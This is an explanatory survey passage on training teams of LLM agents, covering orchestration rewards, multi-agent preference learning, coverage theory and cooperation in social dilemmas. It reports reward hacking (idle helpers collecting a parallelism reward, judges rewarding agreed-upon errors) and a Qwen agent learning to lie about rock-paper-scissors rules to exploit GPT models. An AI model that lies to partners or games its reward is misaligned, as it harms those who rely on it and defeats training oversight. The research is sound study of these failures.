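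In PARL, the lead agent's reward has a part for running helpers in parallel, a part for helpers that finish their assignments, and a part for the quality of the result. Without the first, the lead tends to go back to doing one thing at a time. Without the second, it can collect the reward for parallel work by creating helpers that do nothing useful. PARL also counts the steps in the longest chain of work instead of the total. If three helpers take 10, 12 and 30 steps at the same time, that stage counts as 30 steps instead of 52, so adding helpers lowers the count only if it shortens the longest job.

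*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, the survey mentioned earlier, found no other industrial system whose developer had disclosed training the lead agent this way, and Moonshot hasn't released enough detail for others to reproduce the training. In an outside test, *SwarmBench* (2026), Kimi K2.5 kept more helpers running at once than any other model, but it saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. According to the paper, this is because speed depends less on the number of helpers than on whether the lead avoids needless waiting and repeated work.

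## Can preference feedback train a team instead of one model?

Most of the methods in the last section needed a numerical score for the team's result, usually from a game, a test or a known answer. Many tasks have no such score. Someone who reads two travel itineraries can often say which is better without being able to say by how much, or which booking made the difference. RLHF learns a score from such comparisons and uses it to train a single model. The same approach can train a team if the judge compares the outputs of two teams.

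### Comparing joint results

The judge compares two teams' attempts at a task, including everything each agent wrote on every turn, instead of two responses to one prompt. In the Jinja2 case, the judge would compare two merged programs instead of two status messages.

*Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning*, by Liu and colleagues, builds a training framework called MAPL on comparisons of this kind. Each round has four steps:

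1. The agents attempt a set of tasks, and a comparator attempts the same tasks. The comparator is a rival model or team, often just a copy of the current agents. In the first round the agents supply both attempts.
2. A judge picks the better attempt in each pair. Ties are thrown out.
3. The pairs with the best winning attempts go into a buffer (4 out of every 20 in the main experiments).
4. The agents train on the buffer, and the improved agents start the next round.

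Step 4 comes in two versions. The first, MARLHF, fits a reward model to the comparisons and then runs reinforcement learning against it. The reward model takes the joint history as input, meaning everything all agents have seen and written so far, and scores each turn. The fitting works as in ordinary RLHF, except that an attempt's score is the sum of its turn scores.

Suppose a task has two turns, and the reward model scores the winner's turns 0.6 and 0.9 and the loser's 0.8 and 0.2. The totals are 1.5 and 1.0, so the model gives the winner a 62% chance of being preferred. The judge doesn't indicate which turn or agent mattered, so the reward model has to infer this from many comparisons. The agents then train with MAGRPO, the group-comparison method described earlier, using the learned score and a penalty for drifting from their starting policies.

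The second version, MADPO, extends DPO and skips the reward model. Agents that write separately have a simple joint probability, which is the product of their individual probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum. For two agents the loss is

−log sigmoid( m₁ + m₂ )

where mᵢ is the quantity inside the ordinary DPO loss, calculated for agent i's part of the work. It is positive if training has already made the agent favour its part of the winning attempt over its part of the losing one.

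Adding m₁ and m₂ can weaken the correction an agent receives. Suppose m₁ is 2 and m₂ is −1, so agent 2 still favours its part of the losing attempt. The team's total is 1, so the strength of the correction is sigmoid(−1), or 0.27. If agent 2 had trained alone with the same preference, the strength would have been sigmoid(1), or 0.73. Agent 1's preference for the winning attempt therefore cuts agent 2's correction by more than half, which is another form of the credit assignment problem.

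The agents and the comparator can each be decentralised or centralised. In a decentralised team, each agent sees only its own prompt and history and can't send messages. In a centralised team, decisions draw on everything any agent has seen. Liu and colleagues tried three combinations: both decentralised, both centralised, and decentralised agents with a centralised comparator.

### Results on four tasks

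Each task splits the work between two agents built on Qwen models. The summary and coding tasks are like those described earlier. In the first, one agent writes a short summary and the other a detailed one, and in the second, one writes a helper function and the other the main function. In the function-calling task, each agent issues calls to software tools, and the combined calls have to satisfy the user's request. In the travel task, one agent arranges transport and accommodation while the other picks meals and attractions. A travel plan "passes" if it makes sense, for example by placing each dinner in the city where the traveller is that day, and "succeeds" if it also meets the budget and the user's requirements.

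The table shows percentages averaged over five runs. The single models are about as large as the two agents put together.

| Who works, and how they trained | Summaries | Coding | Function calls | Travel, pass | Travel, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One model** | | | | | |
| Untrained | 30.3 | 56.3 | 47.5 | 71.3 | 9.6 |
| GRPO | 91.7 | 61.8 | 50.2 | 74.5 | 25.0 |
| PPO | 94.5 | 62.5 | 56.3 | 73.2 | 14.5 |
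| RLHF | 79.4 | 65.0 | 48.3 | 75.6 | 5.6 |
| DPO | 88.0 | 44.2 | 49.2 | 59.8 | 3.8 |
| **Two untrained agents** | | | | | |
| In parallel | 22.9 | 50.0 | 12.8 | 66.2 | 8.3 |
| One after the other | 21.7 | 62.5 | 25.5 | 66.9 | 10.0 |
| With discussion | 22.3 | 25.0 | 9.8 | 62.5 | 4.2 |
| **Two agents trained on the score itself** | | | | | |
| MAGRPO | 93.5 | 71.3 | 43.8 | 76.2 | 12.5 |
| With separate critics | 95.4 | 59.3 | 28.7 | 42.8 | 0.0 |
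| With a centralised critic | 95.2 | 75.2 | 53.4 | 84.3 | 25.0 |
| **Trained on preferences, both decentralised** | | | | | |
| MARLHF | 86.3 | 61.0 | 22.7 | 70.5 | 13.1 |
| MADPO | 92.9 | 58.8 | 15.6 | 41.5 | 0.0 |
| **Trained on preferences, both centralised** | | | | | |
| MARLHF | 92.0 | 64.4 | 38.5 | 76.4 | 14.5 |
| MADPO | 87.4 | 65.8 | 48.3 | 73.6 | 12.5 |
| **Trained on preferences, centralised comparator only** | | | | | |
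| MARLHF | 56.4 | 20.3 | 14.9 | 62.4 | 8.3 |
| MADPO | 74.9 | 16.5 | 11.1 | 40.6 | 4.2 |

The best preference-trained systems scored 65.8% on coding and 76.4% on travel, slightly above the strongest single model on each. One model trained with ordinary RLHF reached 65.0% and 75.6%. The coding test had 16 problems and the travel test had 22 trips, so a lead of 0.8 points equals about an eighth of a problem or a fifth of a trip. On function calling, which had 40 test items, the best preference-trained system scored 48.3%, the same as one model with RLHF and well below the 56.3% of one model with PPO. On the stricter travel measure, one model trained with GRPO succeeded 25.0% of the time, compared with 14.5% for the best preference-trained system.

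### The centralised team is one larger model

All of those best scores come from the centralised arrangement, which is hardly a team in these experiments because a single coordinator reads everything and writes both agents' parts. The paper's configuration lists this coordinator at 4 billion to 8 billion parameters, while the decentralised agents have between 1.7 billion and 4 billion each. The function calls are consistent with this reading, since the centralised systems made about 2.5 calls per agent, much like the single models, while most decentralised pairs made about one each.

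The 65.8% and 65.0% figures therefore compare two ways of training a single model of about the same size. They provide little evidence about whether preferences can teach separate agents to work together. The decentralised rows are the relevant results for that question.

MARLHF raised an untrained parallel pair of agents from 50.0% to 61.0% on coding, from 12.8% to 22.7% on function calling and from 66.2% to 70.5% on travel planning. MADPO improved coding and function calling by less, and it made travel plans considerably worse.

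The trained pairs look weaker when compared with other setups. Two untrained agents working one after the other scored 62.5% on coding and 25.5% on function calling, slightly more than the pair trained with MARLHF. Letting the second agent read the first one's work helped as much as the training did, although it also made the second agent wait. On coding, the MARLHF pair beat a single larger untrained model but lost to a single model trained with RLHF. On function calling, it scored less than half as much as any single model. Function calling is hard for agents that can't communicate, because if a request needs three calls, each agent has to guess which ones its partner will make.

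The same kind of pair did better when trained on the score itself instead of on comparisons. MAGRPO reached 71.3% on coding and 43.8% on function calling, about 10 and 21 points above MARLHF. With a centralised critic, the pair reached 75.2% and 53.4%. Separate agents can therefore learn these tasks fairly well, and much of MARLHF's shortfall comes from learning from comparisons.

The critic-based method worked best with a reliable score, but it was one of the worst when Liu and colleagues used it with an unreliable learned reward model. Results fell to 46.5% on coding, 7.2% on function calling and 37.5% on travel. This fits the researchers' warning, mentioned earlier, that a critic can pass on a reward model's errors.

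### Who did the judging?

A fixed scoring rule, not a person, compared each pair of attempts, and the one with more points always won. This is common in early research on preference learning because it is cheap and repeatable, and it lets researchers measure how much worse a method performs when it learns only from comparisons instead of scores. But it leaves out the difficulties of human feedback, such as inconsistency, fatigue and a liking for confident prose.

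Step 3 also uses the hidden score to keep the pairs whose winning attempts scored highest, which a human judge who only picks winners couldn't do. The paper acknowledges that developers may not have such a score and suggests ranking the pairs with a learned reward model or another measure instead. Its main results don't show how much this would reduce performance.

Training on preferences also took more computing on function calling, where decentralised MARLHF ran for 10 hours on three B200 processors and MAGRPO ran for 4 hours on two.

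### Fresh comparisons and stronger rivals

Developers often train single models on a fixed set of comparisons collected in advance. Liu and colleagues tested whether this works for decentralised pairs of agents, using 80 comparisons and keeping the best 16. They compared this with collecting the same number over four rounds, so that later comparisons came from better agents. Their default method also collected comparisons over four rounds, but gave less weight to older rounds.

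| Comparisons used for training | MARLHF, coding | MARLHF, function calls | MADPO, coding | MADPO, function calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set | 46.4% | 7.5% | 23.0% | 3.1% |
| Fresh in each round | 59.7% | 14.8% | 58.5% | 15.3% |
| Fresh, with older rounds fading | 61.0% | 22.7% | 58.8% | 15.6% |

With a fixed set, both methods left the pair worse at coding than before training. Adding more comparisons to the set didn't help. However many there were, the pair settled into a solution in which one agent did all the work and the other did nothing. The untrained coding model rarely cooperates, so a set of its attempts contains few examples of cooperation for a judge to prefer. Once training has produced a few, the next round of comparisons can reward them. (Travel with MADPO was an exception. Its training collapsed partway through, and the fixed set gave a slightly better result.)

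A stronger comparator often didn't help, even though its attempts are better. Replacing the same-size comparator with a model four times larger lowered MARLHF's score from 86.3% to 66.5% on summaries and from 61.0% to 50.0% on coding, and left function calling unchanged. The paper's explanation is that small agents can't reproduce what the larger model does, so learning that a judge prefers its attempts gives them little useful information.

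Learning from the solutions of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much stronger model from another family, lowered the summary scores of both methods but raised MADPO from 58.8% to 65.7% on coding and from 15.6% to 22.7% on function calling. The coding score is the best for any decentralised pair trained on preferences and about equal to that of one model trained with RLHF. However, it isn't clear that the comparison with the single model is fair, because the pair learned from a far more capable model.

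The centralised comparator was the worst choice for coding, where the pairs fell to 20.3% and 16.5%. But it has an advantage that training cannot give separate agents. In the travel task, for example, a coordinator can choose a restaurant in Chicago because it has just booked a night there. An agent that picks restaurants without seeing the bookings can learn that judges like the Chicago restaurant, but not when to choose it.

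Adding a third agent made little consistent difference. MARLHF's score fell from 22.7% to 18.4% on function calling and rose from 70.5% to 72.6% on travel. The judge gives one verdict per comparison regardless of team size, so more agents have to learn from each verdict.

### What a fixed set of comparisons leaves out

The idle coding agents are an example of poor coverage because the data didn't contain the behaviour they needed to learn. In *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked how much a fixed set of comparisons has to cover before an algorithm can learn from it. The required coverage depends on whether the agents have the same goal.

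For one learner, it can be enough for the data to cover the best policy, a condition called single-policy coverage. Suppose a learner can choose A, B or C, and there is plenty of data about A and B but none about C. A cautious algorithm rates each option at the lowest value consistent with the data. If A is the best option, the data are enough to establish that it is good, so the algorithm will choose A or something provably almost as good, without needing to know the value of C.

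This reasoning fails when agents have different rewards, because the goal is then usually a Nash equilibrium. An outcome is an equilibrium only if no agent would gain by changing its own action alone, so recognising one requires information about actions the agents did not take.

The proof uses two games that look identical in the data. In an illustrative version, two agents compete for a contract, and each can send a short or a long proposal. If the proposals are the same length, the client splits the contract evenly. Otherwise, the client gives all of it to the agent whose proposal is the length it prefers. In the first game, the client prefers short proposals.

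| Client prefers short | Agent 2 sends short | Agent 2 sends long |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 sends short** | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0 |
| **Agent 1 sends long** | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |

In the second game, the client prefers long ones.

| Client prefers long | Agent 2 sends short | Agent 2 sends long |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 sends short** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 1 |
| **Agent 1 sends long** | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |

The only equilibrium of the first game is for both agents to send short proposals, and in the second it is for both to send long ones. Suppose that in every recorded case the two proposals were the same length. The data cover the equilibrium of both games, but each agent received 0.5 every time, so even a million such comparisons would provide no information about which client the agents are dealing with.

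No algorithm can do well in both games. The usual measure of failure is the Nash gap, which adds up how much each agent could gain by changing only its own policy. If agent 1 sends a short proposal with probability p and agent 2 does so with probability q, the gaps are

first game: 1 − (p + q)/2

second game: (p + q)/2

They always add up to 1, so at least one is 0.5 or more. If both agents learn to send short proposals and the client turns out to prefer long ones, each could gain 0.5 by switching.

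Adding a case where the lengths differed would have solved the problem. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in general, it is enough for the data to cover an equilibrium and every outcome that one agent could reach by deviating alone, a condition called unilateral coverage. Their algorithm picks the policies with the smallest Nash gap under cautious assumptions.

Unilateral coverage takes much less data than covering every combination of actions. Three agents with ten options each have 10³ = 1,000 possible combinations. If each agent always picks the same option in equilibrium, unilateral coverage requires only 28 of them, the equilibrium itself and the 3 × 9 = 27 ways that one agent could deviate from it. This is still hard to meet, because a developer who doesn't know the equilibrium can't tell which 28 to collect, and a language model has far more than ten possible messages. The theorem handles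 the large number of messages by assuming that rewards depend linearly on known features, so that one observation is informative about others. The algorithm in the proof also takes too long to run in practice.

In some games a weaker condition may be enough. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) studies a game in which two policies compete for a judge's preference. Its guarantee can rely on an opponent that the data cover better than the worst-covered one, but becomes looser to the extent that this opponent is a weaker test.

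### Do deviations help in practice?

Zhang and colleagues also ran experiments with small neural networks and simulated preferences. They trained expert agents, then built datasets of equal size from different mixtures of play. The table shows the average return in the cooking game Overcooked and in a game where each agent must reach a target that only its partner can see at first. Higher returns are better, including when they are negative.

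| Recorded play | Overcooked | Hidden targets |
|---|---|---|
| Experts only | 3.4 | −29.0 |
| Three parts experts, one part random play | 35.3 | −18.8 |
| Two parts experts, one part experts with one weaker partner, one part random play | 221.8 | −18.8 |
| Equal parts of these three and of all-beginner teams | 238.9 | −18.9 |

Data from experts alone gave the worst results in both games. A reward model trained only on good play has little basis for telling good play from bad. In the hidden-targets game, adding random play fixed this, and adding cases with one weaker partner brought no further improvement. In Overcooked, those cases helped greatly, although results varied a lot from run to run. The choice of data hardly mattered in a third game, and in a fourth, which required precise movements, more expert play gave better results.

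The results are useful to anyone collecting comparisons, but they don't really test the theorem, which is about agents that each have their own reward. The training method maximised the agents' combined reward, and in the one game with opponents the researchers kept the opponent's policy fixed, so the experiments only covered teamwork.

If all the agents share one reward and can all see everything, a designer can treat them as a single learner whose action is the combination of everyone's actions. Data covering the best combination can then be enough, because no agent could gain by leaving it. But the data must cover the best combination, not just any equilibrium. In the Jinja2 payoff table, both agents writing True is also an equilibrium, and the agents would learn nothing about False from examples of that combination, however many they saw.

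Liu and colleagues used tasks with shared goals, so the impossibility result doesn't explain why fixed comparisons failed on coding. A simpler and better explanation is that the fixed set contained hardly any good joint solutions, so it didn't meet even the weaker condition. Their decentralised agents also fall outside the single-learner case, because neither could see what the other was writing.

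### When some of the comparisons are wrong

*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) extends this theory to data that someone has tampered with. Each comparison has a separate label for each agent, recording which attempt was better for that agent. An attacker who can see the whole dataset may change up to a fraction ε of it in any way.

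If the data cover everything well, the bound on the algorithm's Nash gap grows roughly in proportion to the corrupted share, ε. With only unilateral coverage, the bound grows with √ε, which is much worse when ε is small. Reducing ε from 4% to 1% divides the first bound by about four but only halves the second. Both bounds also grow with the number of agents.

Finding a Nash equilibrium can take impractically long with many agents. The paper therefore offers a faster method that seeks a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which agents follow a shared plan and none would gain by deciding in advance to ignore it. The guaranteed bound still grows with √ε. Nika and colleagues describe unilateral coverage as necessary and sufficient for meaningful guarantees, citing earlier work on games with several learners.

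The theory also applies to biased raters, like those in the earlier discussion of sycophancy. If raters should choose an agreeable answer 50% of the time but choose it 55% of the time, the effect is about the same as an attacker changing 5% of the labels. More data reduces the part of the bound that comes from chance but not the part that comes from ε, because the extra labels have the same bias.

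### Could a judge of the joint result still reward agreement?

Judging the team's joint result removes one reason for agents to flatter each other, since a pleasing message is rewarded only if it improves that result. If the judge runs the program or checks the answer, agents gain nothing by agreeing on a mistake, but a judge who only reads the result may be easier to mislead.

Suppose two teams each write a briefing, with one agent writing the summary and another the details. Team A gives the same wrong date in both parts, while team B gives the wrong date in the summary and the right one in the details. A reader will probably notice that team B contradicts itself, but can only catch team A's error by knowing the date or looking it up. Suppose the reader catches team A's error with probability d. If they catch it, they always prefer team B. If they don't, they prefer team A 70% of the time.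 The reader therefore prefers team A with probability 0.7 × (1 − d), which is more than half whenever d is below about 29%.

The reward is shared, so training on that verdict would discourage everything team B wrote, including the correct date. It would also reinforce the agent in team A that repeated its partner's mistake. The theorems of Shapira and colleagues should also apply to MARLHF, because it uses the same formula to turn comparisons into scores and differs only in comparing whole attempts instead of single responses. Real judges may not behave like the reader in this example, and nobody appears to have trained a team on their preferences to find out.

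Liu and colleagues' scoring rules show how easily a judge can reward the appearance of teamwork. Their rule for summaries gives up to 0.6 of its 3 points for vocabulary that the two summaries share, and none for agreement with the Reddit post. Two summaries that repeat the same invented detail can therefore score as well as two accurate ones, so MADPO's 92.9% on this task doesn't measure accuracy. On coding, the rule gives 1.5 of its 4 points for a main function that makes real use of its partner's helper, and at most 1 for passing the tests. As the paper describes the rule, a program that uses the helper but fails every test could outscore one that passes them all without it.

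A direct test would be to train the same pair of agents twice on questions with known answers. In the first run, the judge would see only the joint answer, and in the second, the judge would also see whether it was correct. Researchers could then measure how often agents from each run gave up a right answer because their partner had a wrong one.

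## What does joint training do when the agents' interests conflict?

Most of the jointly trained agents described so far shared a reward, so whatever helped the team helped each of them. When each agent learns from its own reward, joint training can leave all of them worse off than before. Researchers have found ways to prevent this in small games, mainly by training agents to cooperate only with partners that cooperate back.

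### Why self-interested learners drift to defection

The standard test is the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents play the same dilemma repeatedly and can respond to each other's earlier moves. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, used these payoffs over ten rounds:

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
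| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, defecting earns more points whatever the partner does. Repeating the game can make cooperation worthwhile, but only if the partner retaliates strongly enough. Suppose agent 2 cooperates 90% of the time after agent 1 cooperates and 50% of the time after agent 1 defects. After the first round, always cooperating earns agent 1 an average of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 points per round, while always defecting earns 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3. Ordinary reinforcement learning treats agent 2 as a fixed part of the environment, so it teaches agent 1 to defect.

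But agent 2 is also learning. Once agent 1 always defects, agent 2 earns 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it learns to defect too, and both agents end up with 1 point per round. Agent 1's update didn't account for this because it was based on how agent 2 had been playing, not on how agent 2 would change in response. If agent 2 had cooperated only 10% of the time after a defection, always defecting would have earned agent 1 just 1.4 points per round, and agent 1 would have learned to cooperate. So two agents that start out cooperative can both learn to defect if they forgive defections too often.

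This problem is much older than language models. As Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues recount in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Sandholm and Crites showed in 1996 that simple learning agents end up defecting in this game, and Foerster and colleagues found in 2018 that the same is true of policy-gradient methods.

### Language models become greedy too

Those early agents started with no knowledge, whereas language models have absorbed human norms that might protect them from the same outcome. Piche and colleagues tested this with open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 4 billion to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models with a multi-agent version of GRPO in which each agent maximized only its own reward. The models played the prisoner's dilemma, but the prompts called the moves A and B and didn't name the game, so that the models couldn't simply recall it.

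The researchers also used two bargaining games. In Split No-Comm, the agents divide hats, books and balls without talking, and each can see how much the other values every item. In Trust-and-Split, they have to communicate. Each round works as follows:

1. Each agent privately receives a hand of rock, paper or scissors. The agent with the winning hand values the coins more.
2. The agents take turns sending one message each.
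3. Each agent proposes how many of ten coins to keep.
4. If the proposals add up to more than ten, the agents receive coins in proportion to what they asked for. Otherwise, each gets what it proposed.
5. Both agents see the hands and proposals before the next round.

Suppose a coin is worth 10 points to the agent with the winning hand and 1 point to the other, the same two values as in Split No-Comm. The best joint plan is for both agents to be honest about their hands and let the winner take everything, since each will win some of the time. The table shows the average payoffs if each agent wins half the time.

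| | Agent 2 lets the winner take all | Agent 2 always claims all ten |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 lets the winner take all** | 50, 50 | 25, 52.5 |
| **Agent 1 always claims all ten** | 52.5, 25 | 27.5, 27.5 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma. Claiming everything adds 2.5 points to an agent's own average and takes 25 points from its partner's.

With ordinary joint training, every model family ended up at roughly the greedy payoff in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, all the models started above that level and then fell, which is good evidence that training removed cooperation they already had. The bargaining games are weaker evidence of this, because although the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy play before collapsing, Llama and Gemma started with low scores and went straight to greedy play. In Trust-and-Split, the trained agents told each other the truth about their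 hands but still claimed all the coins.

### Exploiting a model that cannot learn

Piche and colleagues next trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 agent against GPT-5 nano, a small closed model from OpenAI, in Trust-and-Split. GPT-5 nano was not updated, so this was not joint training. After about 150 training steps, the Qwen agent began earning more at GPT-5 nano's expense, and the gap between their earnings kept growing.

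The Qwen agent sometimes lied about which hand beats which. With the coin values above, if an agent with the losing hand convinces a cooperative partner that its hand wins, the agent gets 10 points instead of 5 and the partner gets nothing instead of 50. GPT-5 nano accepted these claims, although the rules of rock-paper-scissors are common knowledge.

The researchers exploited GPT-OSS-120B, a larger OpenAI model with public weights, in the same way. In one example they examined, its reasoning covered the arithmetic but not the possibility that its partner was lying. Both models ran at a low reasoning setting, and a stronger model or one that reasoned for longer might have caught the lies. The GPT-5 nano result also comes from a single training run. Still, the exploiting agent was much smaller than GPT-OSS-120B, and it was rewarded only for its own points, not for lying.

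### Shaping how a partner learns

One solution, called opponent shaping, is to have each agent consider how its behaviour affects what its partner learns. Foerster and colleagues introduced it in 2018 with LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness). An ordinary learner improves its payoff against its partner's current policy, whereas a LOLA learner simulates the partner's next update and improves its payoff against the updated policy.

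In the prisoner's dilemma, LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. However, LOLA's computation grows with the square of the number of parameters, so a model ten times larger needs about a hundred times as much. LOLA also assumes that the partner is an ordinary learner, which is wrong if the partner uses LOLA too.

Advantage Alignment, the method of Duque and colleagues, avoids simulating the partner's update. It assumes that the partner favours actions that pay it well. If the learner does well after something the partner did, it should make that action pay off for the partner, so that the partner does it more often. The method therefore multiplies the learner's past advantages by the partner's current one. The weight on the learner's action at turn t is

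A_t + β · γ · B_t · (γ · A_(t−1) + γ² · A_(t−2) + …)

A is the learner's advantage and B is the partner's, meaning how much better than expected each did. The discount γ makes recent turns count more, and β sets the strength of the added term (it is unrelated to the β in RLHF). A positive weight makes the action more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

Suppose γ and β are both 1, and cooperating lowers the learner's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 3. If the learner's past advantages add up to +2, the weight on cooperating is −1 + 3 × 2 = +5. If they add up to −2, it is −1 + 3 × (−2) = −7. The table also shows the weights on defecting, assuming it has the opposite effects.

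| Learner's past advantages | Weight on cooperating | Weight on defecting |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | +5 | −5 |
| 0 | −1 | +1 |
| −2 | −7 | +7 |

With no history, the weights are the same as in ordinary training, so training pushes the learner towards defecting. In the prisoner's dilemma, the learner's past advantages tend to be positive when its partner has been cooperating and negative when its partner has been defecting. A policy that can see the previous moves therefore learns to match its partner's recent moves, which is roughly tit-for-tat.

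This makes always cooperating better for the partner than always defecting. Over ten rounds against tit-for-tat, always cooperating earns the partner 10 × 3 = 30 points, while always defecting earns 5 + 9 × 1 = 14. A partner that knew when the game would end could earn 32, but only by cooperating until the last round and then defecting.

Duque and colleagues prove that LOLA's update contains a similar product of the two agents' advantages, and that Advantage Alignment leaves any Nash equilibrium unchanged. Cooperation is therefore stable once agents have reached a cooperative equilibrium, but the added term can't lead two agents that already defect every time to cooperate.

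### How well does Advantage Alignment hold up?

Piche and colleagues trained language models with Advantage Alignment eight times in each game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents cooperated with each other and with a partner that always cooperated. Against a partner that always defected, they lost only the first round and then retaliated. They scored about 9 points over ten rounds, compared with 10 for an agent that defected from the start. In Trust-and-Split, they almost always claimed all the coins when their partner was greedy.

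Training wasn't fully reliable. In both Split No-Comm and Trust-and-Split, two of the eight runs ended in persistent defection, and one prisoner's dilemma run was unstable. The failed runs eventually produced text that broke the games' format, so the cause may have been a technical fault in training rather than the method's incentives.

β also had to be set carefully. If it is too small, the agents become greedy, as in ordinary training. If it is too large, an agent can increase the added term by doing badly itself, because its own negative past advantage multiplied by its partner's negative advantage is positive. The researchers used 0.5 for the prisoner's dilemma, 1 for Split No-Comm and 2 for Trust-and-Split, so a developer would probably have to tune it again for a new task.

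As a harder test, Piche and colleagues froze their Advantage Alignment agents and trained ordinary self-interested agents against them in Trust-and-Split, to see whether the new agents could learn to exploit them. The new agents learned to cooperate, because greed no longer increased their reward. This result contrasts sharply with the one for GPT-5 nano, but the test used only the six agents whose training had succeeded. Advantage Alignment took about as long as ordinary joint training, roughly 48 hours on one H100 processor for each Trust-and-Split run.

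### Rewarding the total payoff

A simpler way to remove the conflict is to reward every agent for the sum of all their payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the total is 6 if both cooperate, 5 if one does and 2 if neither does, so cooperating always raises the total.

Piche and colleagues trained agents this way in Trust-and-Split. The agents earned the highest possible reward when paired with each other, but greedy agents easily exploited them. One reason is that the trained agents had only played with cooperative partners. But training them against greedy partners might not have helped, because the reward discourages retaliation. With the coin values above, continuing to share with a greedy partner produces an average total of 25 + 52.5 = 77.5, while retaliating produces 55. Retaliating would raise the total only if it led the partner to share in later rounds.

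Duque and colleagues found the same weakness in Commons Harvest, the apple-picking game described earlier. Five copies of each trained agent played alongside two agents that overharvested. On a scale where a random agent scores 0, agents trained with Advantage Alignment scored 1.63, those trained with ordinary PPO 0.94, and those trained with PPO on the summed reward 0.39. Each score comes from the best of ten training runs, so a typical run would probably score lower. In Mao and Perrault's version of this game, agents trained on a shared team score did show restraint, but they all had the same goal and none was trying to take advantage of the others.

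### Explicit moral rewards

A developer can also reward an agent for following a rule about how to treat others. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) tried this with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model in a prisoner's dilemma where the highest payoff is 4 instead of 5. One reward was the agents' total payoff, and another was a penalty of 3 for defecting against a partner that had cooperated in the previous round. The table shows which move each reward favours and by how much, counting only the current round.

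| Reward | After the partner cooperated | After the partner defected |
|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | Defect, by 1 | Defect, by 1 |
| Total payoff | Cooperate, by 2 | Cooperate, by 2 |
| Penalty only | Cooperate, by 3 | No preference |
| Own payoff and penalty | Cooperate, by 2 | Defect, by 1 |

The last row describes tit-for-tat without any model of how the partner learns. Any penalty above 1 would be enough in this game, because defecting always gains exactly 1. In a game where the gain varies or is unknown, the developer would have to guess how large to make the penalty.

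The researchers trained the model against a fixed tit-for-tat partner and, separately, against another learning model. Against the fixed partner, the model rewarded for its own payoff learned to defect, although always cooperating would have earned it 3 points per round and always defecting only about 1. It ignored the retaliation that followed, probably because the reward scored one move at a time. The models with a penalty learned not to defect against a cooperator, and the model rewarded for the total learned to cooperate. Results were similar when two models learned together, with slightly more defection under the total reward and the combined one.

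Moral rewards also partly reversed the effects of selfish training. When the researchers switched from the selfish reward to either the penalty or the total payoff halfway through training, the models became more cooperative.

Tennant and colleagues tested whether the training generalised by giving the models four other payoff tables and new names for the moves. The models trained with only the penalty almost never defected against a cooperator in any of these games. The model trained on the total payoff cooperated almost regardless of the payoffs, even in a game where the total is highest if both agents defect. It seems to have learned to always cooperate instead of to maximise the total, which makes sense because both goals called for the same behaviour in training.

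These new games were still small payoff tables. In another test, the researchers kept the original names for the moves but swapped their meanings, and the models' behaviour changed, which suggests that what they learned depended partly on particular words. Applying the penalty to ordinary work would also require a definition of defection. In the Jinja2 case, one agent misreported a default value by mistake, and a program that treated every false report as a betrayal would penalise such mistakes.

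### Learning to infer a partner's strategy

An agent can also learn reciprocity without a special reward if it trains with enough different partners. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, the Google experiment with small neural networks mentioned earlier, each learning agent played half its games with another learner and half with simple fixed strategies. Five random probabilities defined each fixed strategy, one for the first move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The learners weren't told which kind of partner they had, so they had to infer this from the partner's moves and adapt over 100 rounds.

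Adapting makes an agent vulnerable to extortion, in which another agent gets it to cooperate for an unfairly small share of the reward. In this experiment, mutual cooperation paid each agent 1, mutual defection paid 0, and a lone defector got 2 while the other agent lost 1. Suppose an extorting agent cooperates 60% of the time after the adapting agent cooperates and never after it defects. The adapting agent earns 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2 per round if it always cooperates, compared with 0 if it always defects. When it always cooperates, the extorting agent earns 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4 per round.

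Two agents that try this on each other both reward cooperation and punish defection. According to the paper, this is why learners trained on the mixture of partners ended up cooperating. When the researchers told each learner what strategy its partner would use, or that it was facing another learner, training ended in mutual defection. This is probably because an agent that already knows its partner's type has less need to respond to the partner's moves, so the partner has less influence over it.

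Language models already adapt to what they read in a conversation, so the paper suggests that training them with varied partners could have the same effect. The study did not test this, and the networks it used had a memory of just 128 numbers. One of its two training methods was unstable when two extorting agents trained together, and some of those runs fell back into defection.

The partners may need to differ substantially from one another. When Piche and colleagues trained language models without the Advantage Alignment term, against a mixture of current and earlier versions of themselves, the models didn't learn to cooperate. Earlier versions of a greedy agent may be too similar to provide the variety of partners that the Google networks had.

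### Who sets the reward?

If one company runs all the agents, it can give them a common reward. For example, if the agents compete for the same processors, the company could reward each one for the total work they all complete. Exploitation is then a concern only if outside agents can join.

Training agents on their total payoff is harder when they act for different people or organisations. Suppose a buyer values a machine at 100 and it costs the seller 60 to make. Any sale creates a total gain of 40, whether the price is 61 or 99, because the price only moves money between them. A buyer's agent trained on the total payoff would have no reason to prefer a price of 61 to 99, so few buyers would want to use it.

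Tewolde and colleagues similarly object that the general approach of training cooperative agents depends on ethical users or developers choosing to deploy them. This is a serious problem for agents that always cooperate. With the Trust-and-Split payoffs above, someone would always earn more by deploying a greedy agent instead.

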